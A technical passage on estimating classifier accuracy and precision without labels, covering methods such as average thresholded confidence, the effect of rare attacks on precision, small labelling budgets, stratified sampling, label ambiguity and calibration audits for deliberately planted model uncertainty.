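Garg and colleagues also proposed a practical method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), which works well for many ordinary changes. It uses labelled past data to choose a threshold $t$ on a score $s(x)$, such as the maximum prediction score, so that the share of inputs below $t$ equals the error rate. The estimated error rate on new data is then the share of new inputs below the same threshold:

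$$\widehat{\text{error}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,s(x_i) < t\,]$$

Each term in the sum is 1 if the score is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. If a classifier is wrong about 80 of 1,000 labelled images, and 80 of the 1,000 score below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 1,500 of 10,000 new images score below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 15 per cent.

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with several simpler methods. One estimates accuracy as the average maximum score. Another trains two networks on the same data from different random starts and uses the share of inputs on which they disagree as the estimated error rate. The table shows how far each method's estimates were from the true accuracy on average, in percentage points. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 group ImageNet photographs into broad classes, so the new data can include kinds of animal or object that were missing from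 the training data.

| New data | Average score | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected images | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, newly collected images | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Living-17, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate method in every row, but its error was nearly three times as large for new kinds of animals as for familiar ones.

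ATC is also a poor check on a flagged region. If a search flags inputs because of their low scores, most of them will also fall below ATC's threshold, so ATC will estimate an error rate close to 100 per cent whether or not the classifier is wrong. It would also count the attacked frog photograph D, which has a "bird" score of 0.97, as correct. ATC is better suited to monitoring a whole stream of ordinary data.

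A second model can supply information that the classifier's own scores lack. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) runs a broadly trained model such as CLIP on the same images, blends its scores with the classifier's, and estimates the classifier's accuracy from how well it agrees with the blend. Over 18 tests, the estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, compared with 6.7 for the best earlier method and 8.5 for ATC. Replacing CLIP's predictions with random ones raised the average error to 8.1, so most of the improvement over ATC came from CLIP's predictions. No method was best on every test. On MNIST, the new method was off by 12.4 points, while averaging the classifier's top score for each image was off by 2.0.

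The two sets of tests also gave different results for ATC. On newly collected images for CIFAR-10, Garg and colleagues measured an error of about 3 points, while Li, Zhao and colleagues measured about 12. The later team included networks saved at different stages of training, which may explain some of the difference. Neither team tested attacked images. A second model might expose some attacked images, since attacks made for one network often fail on another.

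Label-free estimates of precision are much less reliable than those of accuracy. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each predicted class, which lowered the average error of ATC's accuracy estimates from 4.4 to 3.5 points on three image datasets with rare classes. When the paper extended this approach to each class's precision and recall, the precision estimates were off by 27 points on average and the recall estimates by 15, even with separate settings for each class. These figures concern ordinary classes such as types of skin lesion, but they give little reason to trust a label-free estimate of how many flags are correct.

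Some newer methods have assumptions that are easier to see. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares a detector's outputs with the class shares in its training data, and most of its estimated error rates were within 0.1 of the true ones. This comparison is most convincing when the class shares have not changed much. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a program to predict accuracy from how much the data have changed, but it needs a small labelled data set to adapt the program to each new classifier.

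### The effect of rarity on precision

With labels, one can count how many flags are right, but the result depends heavily on how common bad inputs are. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are attacked. A detector with a recall of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent flags 95 attacked inputs and 9,999 harmless ones. Its precision is 95/10,094, or 0.9 per cent. In general, if $r$ is the recall, $a$ the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ the share of bad inputs,

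$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + a(1-\pi)}.$$

| Share of attacked inputs | Precision of the same detector |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

This detector will have a precision of 99 per cent when tested on equal numbers of attacked and harmless inputs. With 100 attacks in a million inputs, it could raise only one false alarm per 10,500 harmless inputs to reach a precision of even 50 per cent. The 0.984 for Unsupervised DeepView on CIFAR-10 likewise applies only to a mix of inputs like the one in its test.

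The detector is still useful at a precision of 0.9 per cent. Attacked inputs are 94 times as common among the flagged inputs as among all inputs, and a person can find 95 of the 100 attacks by reviewing about 10,000 inputs instead of a million. Automatically blocking every flagged input would be much harder to justify.

### What AUC leaves out

AUC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Recall is the share of bad inputs that are flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that are flagged, so AUC doesn't change when bad inputs become rarer. The thresholds useful for catching very rare attacks have low false-alarm rates, which cover only a small part of the plot. Rates below 1 per cent span one hundredth of its width, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC.

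A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall instead. Suppose the outlier scores of harmless inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of attacked inputs follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 3.29. The AUC is then 0.99. The table gives four points on the precision–recall curve, first for a balanced test set and then for 100 attacks in a million inputs.

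| False-alarm rate | Recall | Precision, balanced | Precision, 100 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 98.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 99.8% | 5.5% |
| 0.01% | 33% | 99.97% | 25% |
| 0.001% | 16% | 99.99% | 62% |

When attacks are rare, the user must either miss most of them or accept that most alarms are false. The AUC of 0.99 and the balanced precision don't show this trade-off. Random flagging, the baseline, has an AUC of 0.5 however rare bad inputs are, but its precision equals their share of all inputs, here 0.01 per cent.

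Sun and colleagues drew a precision–recall curve for the boundary cases in Dirty-MNIST and found that their method detected most of them over a wide range of thresholds. This is reassuring for anyone who has to choose a threshold without labels. However, ambiguous digits are common in that test set, so the curve may not be realistic for data in which they are rare.

### What a small labelling budget buys

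A claim of high precision takes few labels to check. Suppose a person labels 60 flagged inputs, drawn at random, and the classifier is wrong about all of them. If the true precision were 95 per cent, the probability of 60 wrong answers would be $0.95^{60}$, or 4.6 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, the precision is therefore at least about 95 per cent. If the classifier is right about one of the 60, the lower limit falls to about 92 per cent. Raising the limit to 99 per cent would take 300 labels, with the classifier wrong on every input.

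Labelling 60 flagged inputs can also expose a bad detector. If its precision is 0.9 per cent, there is a 57 per cent chance that none of the 60 is an attack. The reviewer could then conclude that the precision is at most about 5 per cent, which is enough to reject a claim of 99 per cent.

These calculations hold only if the reviewer draws the inputs at random and fixes the number of labels in advance. Labeling the 60 inputs with the highest outlier scores would give no information about the other flags. The reviewer also has to decide beforehand whether a merely ambiguous input counts as a correct flag.

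Recall takes many more labels to measure, because it depends on errors among the unflagged inputs. If the classifier is wrong about 0.1 per cent of these, a reviewer has to label about 3,000 to expect to find three errors. Suppose a search flags 1,000 of 100,000 inputs, and labelling 60 of the flagged inputs at random has shown that at least 951 of the 1,000 are errors.

| Random labels among the 99,000 unflagged inputs, none of them an error | Errors the search may have missed | Recall could be as low as |
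|---|---|---|
| 300 | 990 | 49% |
| 3,000 | 99 | 91% |

For rare attacks, even 3,000 labels are far too few. In the example with a million inputs, the detector misses five attacks among 989,906 unflagged inputs, so finding three of them would take about 594,000 labels on average. Researchers can instead alter some clean images and count how many the detector flags. This measures recall with few or no labels, but only for the attacks they try.

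To check particular regions, a reviewer can use stratified sampling, which draws a separate random sample from each region. Suppose 1,000 flagged inputs fall into three regions, the smallest of which contains 50. A random sample of 60 inputs would include only three from that region on average, so the reviewer instead labels 20 random inputs from each region.

| Region | Flagged inputs | Errors among 20 labels |
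|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 20 |
| 2 | 150 | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | 2 |

To estimate the overall precision, the reviewer weights each region's precision by its share of the flagged inputs: 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.88. Counting errors among the 60 labels would give 0.53, because the sample over-represents the small regions. The results also suggest repairing region 1, whereas region 3 is mostly false alarms and may be a valid rare class. Splitting the labels across regions makes each region's precision less certain, since even 20 errors out of 20 give a lower bound of only about 86 per cent.

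The same approach also helps among unflagged inputs, but only modestly. Suppose the 99,000 unflagged inputs contain 99 errors, and 75 of them are among the 5,000 inputs closest to the detector's threshold. Splitting 3,000 labels evenly between those 5,000 and the rest would find about 23 errors, compared with about three in a random sample of all 99,000. The standard error of the estimated number of errors would fall only from 57 to 42, because the 24 errors far from the threshold, which would include confident errors with ordinary surroundings, remain hard to find.

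Stratified sampling requires someone to define the regions. *Interpretable Active Learning* (Phillips, Chang and Friedler, 2017) describes regions with readable rules. Its method fits a simple model to the classifier's certainty around one input and turns that model into a few conditions, such as "more than 20 prior offences" and "male" in a data set of arrests. All inputs that meet the conditions form a region, and an expert can decide whether it is worth labelling. Such rules suit tables with named features better than images, where a condition on a single pixel would mean little.

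### Do people find the same inputs ambiguous?

A label shows whether the classifier was wrong, but it takes several people's labels to show whether the input itself is ambiguous. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used CIFAR-10H, a data set that records how people's answers were divided for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They define an image's label uncertainty as

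$$1 - \eta_c + \max_{y \neq c} \eta_y ,$$

where $\eta_y$ is the share of people who chose class $y$ and $c$ is the official class. If 70 per cent of people call an official frog a frog and 20 per cent call it a bird, the label uncertainty is 1 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.5. It is 0 when everyone agrees with the official label, 1 when another class is equally popular, and 2 when everyone agrees on a different class.

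Label uncertainty was below 0.1 on average and for more than 80 per cent of the images. Among the images that leading attack-resistant classifiers got wrong, the average was between 0.17 and 0.23. Classifiers are therefore wrong more often on images that people find ambiguous, but most of their mistakes can't be on such images. If clear images had a label uncertainty of 0.05 and ambiguous ones had 1, an average of 0.2 would mean that only about one misclassified image in six was ambiguous.

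Zhang and Evans also let one of these classifiers skip the 2 per cent of normal images with the highest label uncertainty. This raised its accuracy from 89.7 per cent on all normal images to 90.3 per cent on the rest. By these figures, it would have been wrong about roughly 40 per cent of the skipped images, compared with 10 per cent overall. High label uncertainty is therefore a useful warning sign, though the classifier would still have classified most of these images correctly.

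The study began with known errors, so it does not show whether regions flagged by a label-free search are ambiguous. A reviewer could test this by asking several people to label each sampled input. If they disagree, the input is ambiguous. If they agree on a class other than the classifier's, the classifier made a plain error, and if they agree with the classifier, the flag was a false alarm. Prediction scores are a weak substitute. Zhang and Evans tried using a model's scores to find wrongly labelled images, but the images this method chose did not match those that people found doubtful.

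### Doubt created by the model's owner

A region can also have low prediction scores because someone deliberately lowered them. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) show that a model's owner can make the model look unsure about a chosen group while its answers stay correct. A lender could then send certain applicants through a long manual review and blame the model's uncertainty. A search based on scores would flag the group as an uncertain region, but checking the model's accuracy would not reveal the manipulation.

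A difference in how often the model is certain about different groups may raise suspicion. Phillips and colleagues define a region's uncertainty bias as one minus the ratio of the share of certain predictions inside the region to the share outside it. If 30 per cent of predictions are certain inside and 60 per cent outside, the bias is 0.5. In the arrest data, their model remained less certain about Black people even after their program had selected 2,000 more records for labelling. Nobody had planted that difference, and the measure can't distinguish planted uncertainty from uncertainty with an ordinary cause.

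Labels can, because planted doubt leaves the model underconfident. A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. If it is right about 98 per cent of the inputs to which it gives a score of 0.55, the low scores are unjustified. The auditor in Confidential Guardian runs the model on labelled reference data, sorts the predictions into bins by maximum score, and compares accuracy with the average score in each bin. The expected calibration error, or ECE, combines the bins:

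$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average score. A small group hardly affects this average. If 50 of 1,000 reference inputs have a score of 0.55 and are all correct, and the other bins are perfectly calibrated, the ECE is only 0.0225, even though their bin has a gap of 0.45. The audit therefore fails a model if the gap in any bin exceeds a limit set in advance.

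Rabanser and colleagues tested this on five data sets. In the credit data, the affected group was people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements.

| Data | Share of inputs in the group | ECE before | ECE after | Gap in the affected bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial clusters | 5.3% | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.372 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 1.0% | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.585 |
| Faces | 22.9% | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.329 |
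| Credit | 2.2% | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Income | 8.4% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.092 |

Accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 percentage points on any of the five datasets, but the ECE at least doubled on all of them. The rise of 0.116 for CIFAR-100 is suspiciously large, because changing the scores of 1 per cent of the inputs can move the ECE by at most 0.02. Most of the rise must therefore come from images outside the group. The gaps for the credit and income data were much smaller, and an auditor with few labels might not be able to distinguish them from chance.

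An owner could also show the auditor a different model from the one in use. To prevent this, Confidential Guardian adds a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the owner prove that the scores came from a particular model without revealing the model. The proof takes about 0.4 seconds per reference input for the credit model but an estimated 333 seconds for the face model, so an audit with 1,000 faces would take nearly four days.

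The reference data must include the affected group, because detection became much less reliable when the researchers removed the group's members. A random sample of 300 inputs has about a 5 per cent chance of containing nobody from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population. Failing the audit does not prove bad intent, since ordinary training often produces badly calibrated models.

Once a label-free search has flagged a region, a reviewer can check the classifier's calibration there by labeling a small random sample. Suppose the average score in the region is 0.55, and the classifier gets 59 of 60 sampled inputs right. A well-calibrated classifier would get about 33 right, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Checking by region also avoids a weakness of binning inputs by score. A bin can look well calibrated when it contains an underconfident group and an overconfident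 one that cancel out.

Well-calibrated scores may not help to find errors. A classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time and gives every input a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't separate errors from correct answers. Rabanser (2025) argues in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone cannot correct a poor ranking of inputs by score.
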